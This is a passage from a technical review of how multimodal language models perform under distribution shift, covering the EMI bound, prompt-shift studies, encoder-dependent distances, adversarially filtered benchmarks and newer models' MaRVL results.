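Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to derive the link between distance and performance mathematically. They write P for the distribution of the data on which a model learned to follow instructions and Q for the distribution of the test data. X_v is the visual part of an input, X_t is the text, and D is a measure of how much two distributions differ. They define three kinds of shift:

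| Shift | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | D(P_Xv‖Q_Xv) is large | D(P_Xt‖Q_Xt) is near zero |
| Text | D(P_Xv‖Q_Xv) is near zero | D(P_Xt‖Q_Xt) is large |
| Joint | Pictures change | Text changes too, and perhaps also which text goes with which picture |

A translation is a text shift in this scheme. A visual shift can be a change in concepts, image source or both, so the scheme separates language from content but doesn't distinguish new concepts from new image sources.

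To measure performance, they start from mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For inputs x and answers y it is

I = E[log (P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)))].

If a model gives the same answer to everything, the answer has nothing to do with the input and I is zero. But I also depends on the subject. Answers to medical questions may use a narrow range of words, which keeps mutual information low even for perfect answers. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the mutual information between the inputs and the reference answers, and call the result effective mutual information (EMI):

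EMI = I(inputs, model's answers) − I(inputs, reference answers).

Suppose the reference answers have a mutual information of 2.0 on everyday pictures and 1.0 on medical ones, while the model's answers have 1.8 and 0.7. The model's mutual information falls by 1.1 between the two subjects, but its EMI falls only from −0.2 to −0.3, so most of the drop in mutual information came from the change of subject.

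EMI does not measure accuracy. A model that answered "true" whenever the right answer was "false", and vice versa, would get every MaRVL question wrong without losing any mutual information. In practice, though, EMI correlated moderately with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. For natural shifts, the rank correlation was between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on the model.

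The simplified version of their main result says that the fall in EMI from P to Q is at most

Ĥ · [√D_JS(P_Xv‖Q_Xv) + √D_JS(P_Xt‖Q_Xt)] + 8Δ^(1/4).

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average distance of the two distributions from an equal mixture of them. It is zero if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, if they don't overlap. Ĥ is the greatest combined uncertainty of the reference answers and the model's answers for any one input. Δ is an upper limit on how far the model's overall distribution of answers differs from the reference distribution in the two datasets. The possible loss grows with the sum of the changes in the pictures and the text, plus an extra allowance for a model whose answers already differed from the reference answers.

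This is an upper bound, and often a high one. Even if neither the pictures nor the text change and Δ is only 0.01, the last term is about 2.5. Although the bound adds its terms together, the MaRVL results showed that actual losses need not add up.

The simplified version also assumes that each text still comes with the same mix of pictures, each picture with the same mix of texts, and each input with the same right answers. Taken literally, this excludes a purely visual shift, because if the texts and the mix of pictures that comes with each are unchanged, the pictures overall can't have changed. Translation breaks the assumption too, because a picture that used to come with English questions now comes with Greek ones. Oh and colleagues prove a longer version that drops the assumption and adds terms for these changes, but they tested the simplified one, so how well it predicts real losses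 has to be judged from the experiments.

### Four image conditions in seven languages

To test natural shifts, Oh and colleagues combined four image conditions with seven languages. The familiar condition was a set of 90 English questions about COCO photographs, which resemble the data used to train the tested models. The other three image conditions came from a more varied set of pictures, which the team divided into easy, normal and hard based on how far their embeddings were from the COCO set. GPT-4 translated the questions into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic and Hindi. Of the 28 combinations, 27 are shifted.

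The team tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. Performance fell as the pictures became more distant and when the language changed, and it fell most when both changed. The MaRVL translations approximated this design with two image sets and two languages. The LLaVA results show that a second shift can lower performance further, which was hard to see with mUNITER because its scores were already close to guessing. However, the more varied pictures come with their own questions, so the "visual" shift changes the text as well.

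Over the 27 natural shifts and four models, the correlation between the fall in EMI and the calculated ceiling was 0.565. For 34 artificial shifts, made with blur, frost, typing errors and replaced words, it was 0.746. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 32% of the variation for natural shifts and 56% for artificial ones. Artificial shifts are probably easier to predict because they gradually degrade the same picture or question, while a new set of pictures differs in many ways at once.

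Even the 32% ceiling overstates the role of distance, because it includes Δ, which compares the model's answers with the reference answers and so already contains some information about how well the model did. When the team used only the two distances between inputs, the relationship was weaker but still moderate.

### User prompts over time and between groups

The most extensive evidence on whether loss increases with distance comes from text alone. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) introduced a method, LENS, and applied it to WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models. They kept only the English prompts and divided them by date, place and type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote).

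In each of 192 settings, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on one group of prompts, such as those from light users, and tested it on another, such as those from heavy users. They trained a second copy on data that included the test group, and GPT-4o judged which copy answered better. They did this with three base models, for 57,600 comparisons in all.

Their main distance measure, MAUVE, compares how two sets of embeddings are spread over the same clusters. It is near 1 for similar sets and near 0 for very different ones. Pairs of random samples from all the English prompts scored 0.96 on average.

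| What changed | MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The longer the delay between the training prompts and the test prompts, the less similar they were by MAUVE score and the more often the shifted model lost. The pattern partly held across places too. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar (a MAUVE score of 0.54), and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of the time on California's, compared with an average of 88%.

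The relationship does not hold between different kinds of shift. Different types of user were slightly closer together than different dates, but the shifted model lost about twice as often. Different places were much further apart than different types of user, but the loss was almost the same. Seegmiller and Preum's other three measures, based on word overlap, predictability and another comparison of embeddings, also put types of user closest together.

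The rivals' training data is part of the explanation. On the time tests, the rival had trained on all the prompts up to and including the test month. For the last of the twelve months, only about a twelfth of its training prompts came from that month, so it wasn't very different from the shifted model. Two equally good models with the same rate of ties would each have lost about 41% of the time, so a loss rate of 44% is a small disadvantage. On the other tests, all of the rival's training prompts came from the test group. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, so a rival trained on their prompts may have seen close copies of the test items.

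Loss rates of 87% and 88% are still surprisingly high between two copies of the same base model. Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between random samples of the prompts but didn't report how often a model trained on one random sample lost to a model trained on another. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the loss rate comes from the shift.

### The encoder has training data too

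All of these distances depend on an encoder, whose own training data covers some things better than others. Liu and colleagues faced this problem when they compared MaRVL's photographs with 1,000 from NLVR2. They computed embeddings with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used UMAP to plot them in two dimensions, with similar images close together. The Chinese photographs were mostly separate from NLVR2's, and many of the NLVR2 clusters were of particular kinds of dog. The Indonesian and Swahili photographs also differed from each other, largely because the two regions have different animals.

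Liu and colleagues warned that the clusters may be biased towards ImageNet's concepts. ResNet-50 was trained to distinguish 120 breeds of dog but not to tell a siheyuan from other buildings, so its embeddings may exaggerate the differences between dogs and miss those between houses. NLVR2's photographs formed neater clusters than the Chinese ones, as one would expect if the encoder represented their subjects better. The team got similar maps each time they ran UMAP, but this tests only the projection, not the embeddings it started from.

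For text too, the measured distance depends on the encoder. Many multilingual encoders give a Tamil sentence and its English translation similar embeddings, so they would measure a small shift between the two, while an English encoder might measure a huge one. Either distance shows how unfamiliar Tamil is to the model under test only if that model learned from data similar to the encoder's.

The choice of encoder matters in practice. When Oh and colleagues varied the encoders and the formulas for estimating information and distance, the correlation for natural shifts, originally 0.565, ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. A correlation of 0.27 would be of little use for prediction. Fine-tuning alone can also change the measurements. In *FRAMES-VQA*, the average correlation between an item's question distance and its joint distance rose from 0.34 to 0.48 after PaliGemma was fine-tuned on VQAv2, although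 the items were the same.

Seegmiller and Preum took embeddings from the tested model instead of an outside encoder. This measures what is unusual to that model, but it can miss concepts the model never learned, such as jallikattu if the model mistakes it for a rodeo. Huang and colleagues also used the tested model, and found that some pictures of common objects were far from other pictures of similar objects. Comparing distances from the tested model with those from one or two outside encoders would at least show which distances depend on the choice of encoder.

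### Distance and cause

A large distance also doesn't explain a drop in accuracy. OK-VQA's questions are further from VQAv2's than those of any other dataset in the table, and accuracy on it is 38 points lower. But its questions differ in topic, wording and the knowledge they require, and the distance combines these differences, so it can't show which one mattered. Shapley shares, by contrast, divide up score differences measured by changing the language or the content.

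Distance works better as a check on such an experiment. If researchers replace a test's photographs and keep its questions, the image distance should rise and the question distance should hardly change. A large change in question distance would suggest that something else had changed. The distance between MaRVL's photographs of basketball and NLVR2-style ones would help show how large the image-source shift is when the concept stays the same.

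The largest practical obstacle is that the Mahalanobis formula needs the mean and covariance of the training embeddings. For most commercial models, outsiders have access to neither the training data nor the embeddings. They can substitute a public web collection and an open encoder, but then they measure distance from that collection as the encoder represents it. This estimate could be badly wrong for a model whose developer has bought Tamil newspapers or licensed photographs from Indian agencies.

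Open models reduce this problem but do not remove it. Huang and colleagues had PaliGemma's weights and all of VQAv2, but VQAv2 was only the last stage of the model's training. PaliGemma had already been trained on a broad mixture of images and text, including question-answering tasks. The distances are measured only from VQAv2, so a dataset can be far from it and still resemble PaliGemma's earlier training data.

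## Comparisons with benchmarks built to defeat models

Liu and colleagues thought MaRVL might estimate generalisation better than existing benchmarks because it was hard even though nobody had chosen its items to defeat a model. There is fairly good evidence that choosing items because models get them wrong distorts scores, though often only a little. There is much less reason to think that a test built without models is free of other distortions.

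### How models take part in choosing items

*OODBench* aims to test models on unfamiliar images, but it could not compare candidate images with the training data of commercial models, so it used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, as stand-ins. The images came from four collections that list the objects in each picture, two of mostly everyday scenes and two of city streets filmed from cars. Each stand-in scored how well an object's name matched the picture, and flagged the object as unfamiliar if the score fell below a threshold or the name of something else scored higher. The hard part of the test contains objects that both stand-ins flagged, and the simple part contains those that only one flagged.

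"Unfamiliar" here means that older models failed to match a name with a picture. A cup at the back of a crowded kitchen could qualify, even if the tested model has seen millions of cups. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0% on familiar items, 73.4% on the simple part and 65.1% on the hard part, but some of that drop probably comes from small or half-hidden objects. Wrong labels could also contribute. If a list mentions a cup that isn't in the picture, both older models should give it a low score, and the item goes into the hard part unless a human spot check catches it.

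Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two similar stand-ins made little difference, changing the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points. However, the tested models' errors did influence the design, because the team settled on two stand-ins, rather than one, three or four, after finding that most tested models did worst on the items selected using two.

For *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 pictures of different concepts, from crabs to shopping-cart pages. For each picture, a person wrote a multiple-choice question, tried it on three or four leading models, and rewrote it until at least one of them got it wrong. One question asks for the orientation of the longest scratch on a pair of Crocs. The best of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64.0%.

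Yin and colleagues take the scores as evidence of weak visual understanding and note that no model exceeded 75% in any subject area. But their procedure limits average accuracy to about that level. If, for each question, at least one of four models answers incorrectly, the four models' average accuracy can't exceed 75%. The limit is 67% with three models and about 74% for the test as a whole. Models may answer differently when asked again, and the limit doesn't apply to models that weren't used in the procedure. Still, the procedure guaranteed much of the gap between the scores and 100% before the final test.

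Builders can also filter a large pool of existing questions, as Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) did in *KMMMU*. They started with about 68,000 illustrated questions from Korean examinations, ran four models in turn, and discarded every question that a model answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, or about 5%. A subset called KMMMU-Adv contains the 627 of these that three more models also missed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.4% on this subset and GPT-5 scored 30.6%. Lee and colleagues call the subset "model-dependent" and warn against treating it as a neutral measure of difficulty. The warning applies to all of KMMMU, and to some extent to the six other well-known tests they list whose builders used models to keep them hard.

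The most direct method is to have people write questions that a particular model gets wrong. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave people a picture and a working model and asked them to find such a question. The resulting test, AdVQA, was also hard for many models that had not been used to build it.

Lee and colleagues checked whether their filtering had distorted the mix of questions. Embeddings of the question texts had a similar distribution before and after filtering. This suggests that the range of topics stayed much the same, but the remaining questions could still be unusual in other ways. AdVQA's questions, for example, were hard for PaliGemma even though their embeddings were close to those of ordinary questions.

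### How filtering can change a ranking

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of filtering, but it covers only text. It uses AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items in rounds. An adversary model first converts every item into an embedding. In each round, AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only these embeddings. It then drops the items that most of the classifiers get right, and stops when a round removes few items.

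The team filtered four tests with each of 18 adversary models, then scored all 18 models on the remaining items. Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

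Filtering especially hurt the adversary's performance. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their places, and no model rose. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a text test that people wrote to fool live models. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it, but these results cover too few adversaries to show how general the effect is.

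Filtering a test to keep only the questions that one model misses can reverse the ranking of other models. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right. Model B, built from the same pretrained model, gets 78, and model C, a weaker model of a different type, gets 70. Of the 20 questions that A misses, B gets 5 right and C gets 10.

| Model | All 100 questions | The 20 that A misses | The 30 that C misses |
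|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 67% |
| B | 78% | 25% | 63% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 0% |

If the builders keep only the questions that A misses, C comes first because its errors are less like A's, even though it is the worst model on the full test. If they keep only the questions that C misses, the models stay in their original order, but C looks far worse than it is.

Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on which adversary they used, even when they ignored models related to that adversary. Some of this variation is probably noise. After filtering with strong adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the two sentence tests, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

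Using a panel of models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member can't gain from its own vote. Suppose a question stays in the test if fewer than half of four members answer it correctly. When exactly one of the other three gets it right, the question is removed only if the fourth member does too. A member's vote can therefore only remove questions that the member gets right. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, panel members were still penalized when models answered in a different prompt format from the one used for voting.

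In practice, the damage to a ranking can be limited. MMLU-Pro, a text test of academic knowledge, excludes questions that more than four of eight models solved. Li found that the order of models on the remaining questions changed mainly among those that scored near chance and among descendants of Llama 2, which were related to four of the eight models used for filtering. Li could not establish any reversal among those eight models and the models unrelated to them.

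It is harder to tell whether WorldBench penalises the models its writers used. GPT-5.4 scored 53.0% at the low reasoning setting, which the writers used, and 58.2% at the high setting, which they didn't, but longer reasoning may explain the difference. WorldBench ranks six open models much as three other benchmarks do, with an average correlation of 0.94 between scores. The writers used none of these six, however, so the correlation can't show whether WorldBench penalises the models they did use.

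### Arguments for and against adversarial items

A practical argument for adversarial items is that existing tests become less useful as models improve. Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA because models were approaching human accuracy on VQAv2 while still making obvious mistakes in use. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, oppose adversarial construction but accept the need for harder tests. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as many questions. The usual binomial formula gives about twelve times as many, because scores near 100% vary less, but that is still a large increase.

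Filtering alone doesn't solve this problem. Discarding the questions that every model gets right spreads the scores out but leaves the questions on which models differ unchanged, so McNemar's test gives the same result. Li describes a study of this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Keeping only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty systems solved widened the spread of scores, but the differences between neighbouring systems in the top thirty were still not statistically significant. Filtering a large pool does make it cheaper to run, but making comparisons more precise takes new hard questions, which AdVQA and WorldBench provide.

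People who write questions to fool a model can also find faults that a random sample of questions would rarely expose. *Adversarial NLI* describes its non-expert writers as "remarkably creative at finding and exploiting weaknesses". Training on their examples improved the best results on existing tests of the same task, so the examples were useful beyond the model they were written to fool.

Bowman and Dahl reply that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A developer can top the ranking with a model that makes different errors from the adversary's, as model C does, even if it makes no fewer errors. Avoiding the adversary's training data might be enough to achieve this. Filtering can also remove every question about a skill that the adversary has mastered, so a later model that lacked the skill would not score lower for it.

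A more basic problem is that filtering raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong and the question stays. Suppose 1% of KMMMU's 68,000 original questions had wrong keys, and no model matched them. Those 680 questions would make up about 20% of the 3,466 left after filtering. Korean annotators checked the questions and keys against the original examinations, so the real error rate may be much lower, but filtering still multiplies it by up to twenty.

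Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in real data. Five people had labelled each example in the two sentence tests, and they agreed less on the examples that survived filtering. Agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger. The surviving examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and it isn't possible to tell which from the agreement figures.

Human answers can help distinguish these cases. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a score that rewards questions that people answer better than models and that separate skilled from less skilled respondents. Five trivia experts wrote 399 questions and competed for cash prizes based on this score. One question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in BRICS. The recorded human answer was "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". An ambiguous question would score badly because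 people would fail it too. Yin and colleagues call their WorldBench questions intuitive for people and put them through several rounds of manual review, but their results table has no human score.

Human checks don't remove the bias against the adversary. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score. Bowman and Dahl would accept adversarial competitions held alongside an ordinary benchmark. This seems sensible, since adversarial questions are good at finding faults and ordinary ones are needed to estimate how often those faults matter.

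### Difficulty in tests built without models

Bowman and Dahl also criticize naturally occurring examples because they do nothing to separate a skill from factual knowledge, which can easily dominate the score. Cultural knowledge is part of what one wants to measure with MaRVL, but a low score caused by unfamiliar festivals would be weak evidence of how well a model can compare two pictures.

Tests built by fixed rules also leave out material they could have included. Li examined ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for recommending products and predicting links in databases, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the cases they could have evaluated. MaRVL's selection rules also excluded some concepts, such as those that only one person had proposed.

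Such exclusions can change which model looks better. Let W be the excluded share of the items one cares about, and let D be the difference between two models' scores. When whole questions are missing, the difference over all items is

D_all = (1 − W) · D_kept + W · D_excluded.

Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points on the kept items, which are 40% of the total. B is better overall if it leads by more than 2.7 points on the other 60%, which can't be determined from the kept items. On a test of links between words, Li could restore the missing material, and doing so reversed one of 15 comparisons between models, on only one of the two measures of success. Rankings can therefore be fairly robust to exclusions, but the absence of an adversary doesn't guarantee that they will be.

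Model failure may also affect selection indirectly, because a team has less reason to publish a test on which current models do well. Even if many teams build tests without using models, the published ones will tend to be those that turned out hard, for whatever reason.

MaRVL also relies on very few writers. Two to four people wrote the 253 Chinese statements, or roughly 60 to 125 each. If one of them often wrote statements that require counting small objects, the Chinese score would be lower for reasons unrelated to Chinese culture. The usual standard errors don't include this variation between writers, and it can't be estimated well from so few. New statements written by a second team from the same instructions would show how much the scores depend on the writers, including whether Turkish is really easier for models.

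Human accuracy on MaRVL is high, so wrong or ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain its difficulty. But the people tested read the original statements, so the English translations would need a separate check, preferably by bilingual people who judge both versions.

High human accuracy on a task doesn't rule out that models struggle with its format. On OODBench, GPT-4o's accuracy on familiar items fell from 92.0% to 78.1% when it was asked to reason step by step. That loss is about half as large as its drop from familiar items to the hard part of the test. Lee and colleagues examined 25 mathematics and statistics questions that the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B got right and the reasoning version got wrong. In 18 of them, the reasoning version's main failure was not giving a complete final answer. MaRVL has the same format as NLVR2, so format can explain little of the gap between the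 scores on the two benchmarks of a model fine-tuned on NLVR2.

A blind baseline, which gives a model the text without the pictures, detects a different problem. On MaRVL it should score about 50%, and a much higher score would mean that the text gives answers away. Such clues can't make a test hard, but if only the familiar test had them, they would raise its score and exaggerate the gap. Some benchmarks use blind models to filter questions. MMMU-Pro, which is based on illustrated exam questions, removed those that at least three of four text-only models had solved. This is easier to defend than keeping whatever models get wrong, because a question that can be answered without its picture doesn't test understanding of pictures.

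Comparing matched versions of the same questions can test one explanation at a time. Lee and colleagues took 200 questions that require knowledge specific to Korea and translated the text into English, leaving the pictures and answers unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%. Reading Korean was evidently not the main obstacle for these models. The result is stronger because the test included only questions that other models had failed in Korean, which should have put the Korean versions at a disadvantage.

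Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing local knowledge. This is plausible, but the drop in performance after translation also shows that translation can make a question harder. Korean regulations distinguish small vehicles, defined by engine size, from passenger vehicles, defined by number of seats. While reasoning, one model seemed to translate both terms as the same English expression, and it then applied the wrong rule. A written translation could lose the same distinction.

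A comparison between groups of questions within KMMMU is less informative. Adjusted for subject, a large Qwen3-VL model's score was 13.4 points lower on Korea-specific questions than on the rest. But the four models used as filters had failed every question in both groups. The gap therefore reflects which of those failures a newer model has overcome, and it may be quite different from the gap in the original examinations. MaRVL's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar concepts has an advantage here, because its builders did not first reduce any model's score to zero on both.

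### Altered images and collected photographs

A test can be adversarial without selecting the items that models get wrong. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, started with pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments and added the flag of another country, one of its landmarks, or both. In one version, they pasted a small flag or landmark into a corner of the picture. In another, they used an image generator to place the object in a new scene. The model had to name the object and its country of origin.

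The table shows how often six of the models identified the correct country when the flag came from a nearby country. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers for the generated scenes were the flag's country.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Pasted flag | Generated scene with flag | Errors that named the flag's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 66.7% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 72.5% |
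| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 63.4% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 34.1% | 24.2% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 31.4% | 24.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 97.2% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning and GPT-4.1 scored less than two points apart on the unaltered pictures, but GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-4.1 on the generated scenes with a flag. The wrong answers show that this difference came from how far each model relied on the flag.

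Irawan and colleagues applied the same alterations by rule and kept the results whether or not a model failed, so no model is penalised for having served as the adversary. Other problems remain, because a flag is often good evidence of where a dish comes from and neighbouring countries share many dishes. The researchers gave 130 generated images an average realism rating of 4.49 out of 5, but this doesn't show whether people would ignore the flag.

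Photographs that people collect from ordinary sources, as MaRVL's annotators did, usually show objects in surroundings that fit them. Those surroundings may reveal the country, as in BLEnD-Vis, but users' own photographs will usually contain the same clues.

How much the altered results matter in practice depends on how often such conflicts occur. If 5% of users' photographs contained a misleading flag and GPT-4.1 scored 19.4% on them, as it did on the generated scenes, its overall accuracy would fall only from 65.0% to 62.7%. For someone photographing Filipino food at a restaurant in Brazil, its accuracy could be much closer to 19.4%.

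## Results of newer models on MaRVL

MaRVL has hardly changed since 2021, while newer models have been trained on far more pictures, text and languages. Testing successive models on it can therefore show how its difficulty changes as training data broadens. The comparisons have to stay within one set-up, because a model trained on NLVR2's true-or-false task has an advantage over one that is only prompted. The most useful figure is the difference between a model's NLVR2 and MaRVL scores after the same training and with the same kind of prompt.

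### Models without training on the task

Song and colleagues tested ten models on both datasets in 2024 without fine-tuning them. The table shows six of these models. Much stronger models have since replaced all ten.

| Model | NLVR2 | MaRVL average | Indonesian | Swahili | Tamil | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.4% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 87.1% | 83.2% |
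| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% | 72.0% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| mBLIP | 67.3% | 66.6% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 81.5% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 54.8% | 60.5% | 69.9% | 75.1% |
| Cambrian 8B | 75.4% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 51.8% | 43.4% | 57.9% | 55.3% |

GPT-4V did about as well on MaRVL as on NLVR2, scoring about 14 points below the human score of 96% on each. Unfamiliar content and languages can't explain this gap, because it was just as large on NLVR2, where the statements are in English and describe things like dogs and acorns.

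The shift may have lowered GPT-4V's accuracy even though its average score on MaRVL equals its score on NLVR2. Without Turkish, its MaRVL average would be 80.9%, slightly below its NLVR2 score, and the Turkish items were also the easiest for the 2021 models after translation. If some of MaRVL's statements are simpler than NLVR2's, they could hide a loss of accuracy from unfamiliar concepts or pictures.

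Qwen2-VL had almost the same NLVR2 score as GPT-4V but lost about 15 points on MaRVL. Its published MaRVL average is 66.2%, though its five language scores average 66.8%. Its developers trained it on English and Chinese, and it lost only 6.4 points on the Chinese items but 26.7 on the Swahili ones. Harder Swahili content is unlikely to be the reason, because the 2021 models did slightly better on the Swahili items than on the Chinese ones when both were in English, so most of Qwen2-VL's gap probably came from language. The 6.4-point loss in Chinese could come from the content, from the model's Chinese being weaker than its English, or from harder statements.

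LLaVA-1.6 also had a small gap, but only because it scored close to chance on both tests. Its Tamil score of 43.4% is too far below 50% to be explained by bad luck. A model that always gave the same answer would get about half the items right, so LLaVA-1.6 may have given no usable answer to some of them.

### How fine-tuning in English can open a gap

mBLIP's small gap is more informative, because its scores were well above chance. Its developers connected an image encoder to a multilingual language model, using training data that they had machine-translated from English. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned it on NLVR2's English training set. Its NLVR2 score rose from 67.3% to 85.2%, but its MaRVL average rose only from 66.6% to 75.1%, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 10.1 points.

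The gap between mBLIP's scores on NLVR2 and MaRVL was much smaller before fine-tuning, even with the scores corrected for guessing. The corrected scores were 34.6% on NLVR2 and 33.2% on MaRVL before fine-tuning, and 70.4% and 50.2% afterwards. Fine-tuning made NLVR2 much more familiar to the model, but less than half of the improvement carried over to MaRVL.

After fine-tuning, mBLIP's scores in the five languages were within 1.6 points of each other, so whatever limited its performance affected all five about equally. The cause could have been fine-tuning on the task only in English, NLVR2's narrow range of concepts, or regularities peculiar to NLVR2. Testing the fine-tuned mBLIP on English translations would help to separate the first explanation from the other two, but Song and colleagues didn't run that test.

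Their results for ViLT, an English-only model, suggest that language isn't the whole explanation. After fine-tuning on NLVR2, ViLT scored 73.7% on that benchmark and 63.9% on MaRVL with the statements machine-translated into English. The team also tested a system that used ViLT without that fine-tuning and had GPT-3 write a short program for each statement. For a statement that the left bedroom is empty and the right one isn't, the program had ViLT look for a person in each picture and then combined the answers. This system scored 67.0% on NLVR2 and 63.2% on MaRVL, so the fine-tuned ViLT was 6.7 points better on NLVR2 but only 0.7 points better on MaRVL. The systems differ in other ways too, but the smaller gap on MaRVL is what one would expect if much of what ViLT learned from NLVR2 was useful only on NLVR2.

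Google's PaliGemma models provide a longer series of results after the same kind of fine-tuning. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the first model on NLVR2 and tested it on MaRVL's five languages without further training. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with three sizes of a successor. The last column below is the share of known answers on MaRVL divided by the share on NLVR2, calculated from the published scores.

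| Model | NLVR2 | MaRVL average | Gap | Known answers on MaRVL relative to NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 90.0% | 80.6% | 9.4 | 77% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 91.4% | 83.5% | 7.9 | 81% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 93.9% | 89.5% | 4.4 | 90% |
| PaliGemma 2 28B | 94.2% | 90.6% | 3.6 | 92% |

For mUNITER in 2021, the last figure would have been 17%. All the PaliGemma models were trained on captions in over 100 languages, whereas mUNITER's training captions were all in English.

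The three versions of PaliGemma 2 started from the same image encoder and were trained on the same mixture of pictures and text, so they differ mainly in the size of the language model. The narrowing of the gap from 7.9 to 3.6 points therefore can't come from a larger or more varied set of training pictures. A larger language model may understand Tamil better, know more about festivals, or reason better about what the encoder detects. All three models scored slightly lower on MaRVL at twice the image resolution, so finer detail in the pictures didn't help.

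The gap narrowed partly because scores on NLVR2 had little room to rise, with the largest model within two points of human accuracy. The gap still narrows, but less, when measured by the ratio of errors. The smallest version made 1.9 times as many errors on MaRVL as on NLVR2, and the 28-billion-parameter version made 1.6 times as many.

Steiner and colleagues also fine-tuned their models at several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and the gap depended heavily on the rate. At 0.000003, the 10-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% on held-out NLVR2 examples and 89.4% on MaRVL. At ten times that rate, it scored 86.1% and 67.6%, so the gap grew from about 4 points to more than 18. The larger steps probably overwrote some of what the model had learned about other languages and subjects. A researcher who used only the higher rate might have concluded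 that the model had never learned to handle MaRVL's content.

### Why translation began to lower scores

In 2021, machine translation into English raised every multilingual model's score on MaRVL. Song and colleagues found that it lowered the scores of the two strongest models they tested with translation.

| Model | Original languages | Machine-translated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.1% | 76.1% | −6.0 |
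| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 70.2% | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53.2% | 54.7% | +1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 52.9% | 54.5% | +1.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 53.9% | 58.9% | +5.0 |
| CCLM, fine-tuned on NLVR2 | 66.1% | 72.1% | +6.0 |

Translation spares a model from reading a language it knows poorly, but it also changes or loses some of the meaning. For CCLM, a multilingual model trained on the task only in English, the benefit outweighed the loss. GPT-4V could already read all five languages well, so translation helped it little and mostly made its input less accurate.

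One Chinese statement says that the right-hand picture contains apples coloured *qinglüse*, a green with a hint of cyan. Google's English translation used "turquoise", which is much bluer. GPT-4V judged the Chinese statement correctly and the English one incorrectly. Its mistake was reasonable given the English wording, since people wouldn't normally call a green apple turquoise.

Mistranslated words explain only part of the drop. On the Chinese items, GPT-4V scored 83.2% with the original statements, 78.4% with machine translation and 79.9% with the human translation from the MaRVL project. Because the two translations gave similar scores, Song and colleagues conclude that the method of translation has little influence. But GPT-4V scored lower on both than on the original, so even careful translation may have lowered accuracy by about 3 points. That difference is only about 33 items, and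 some of it could be due to chance.

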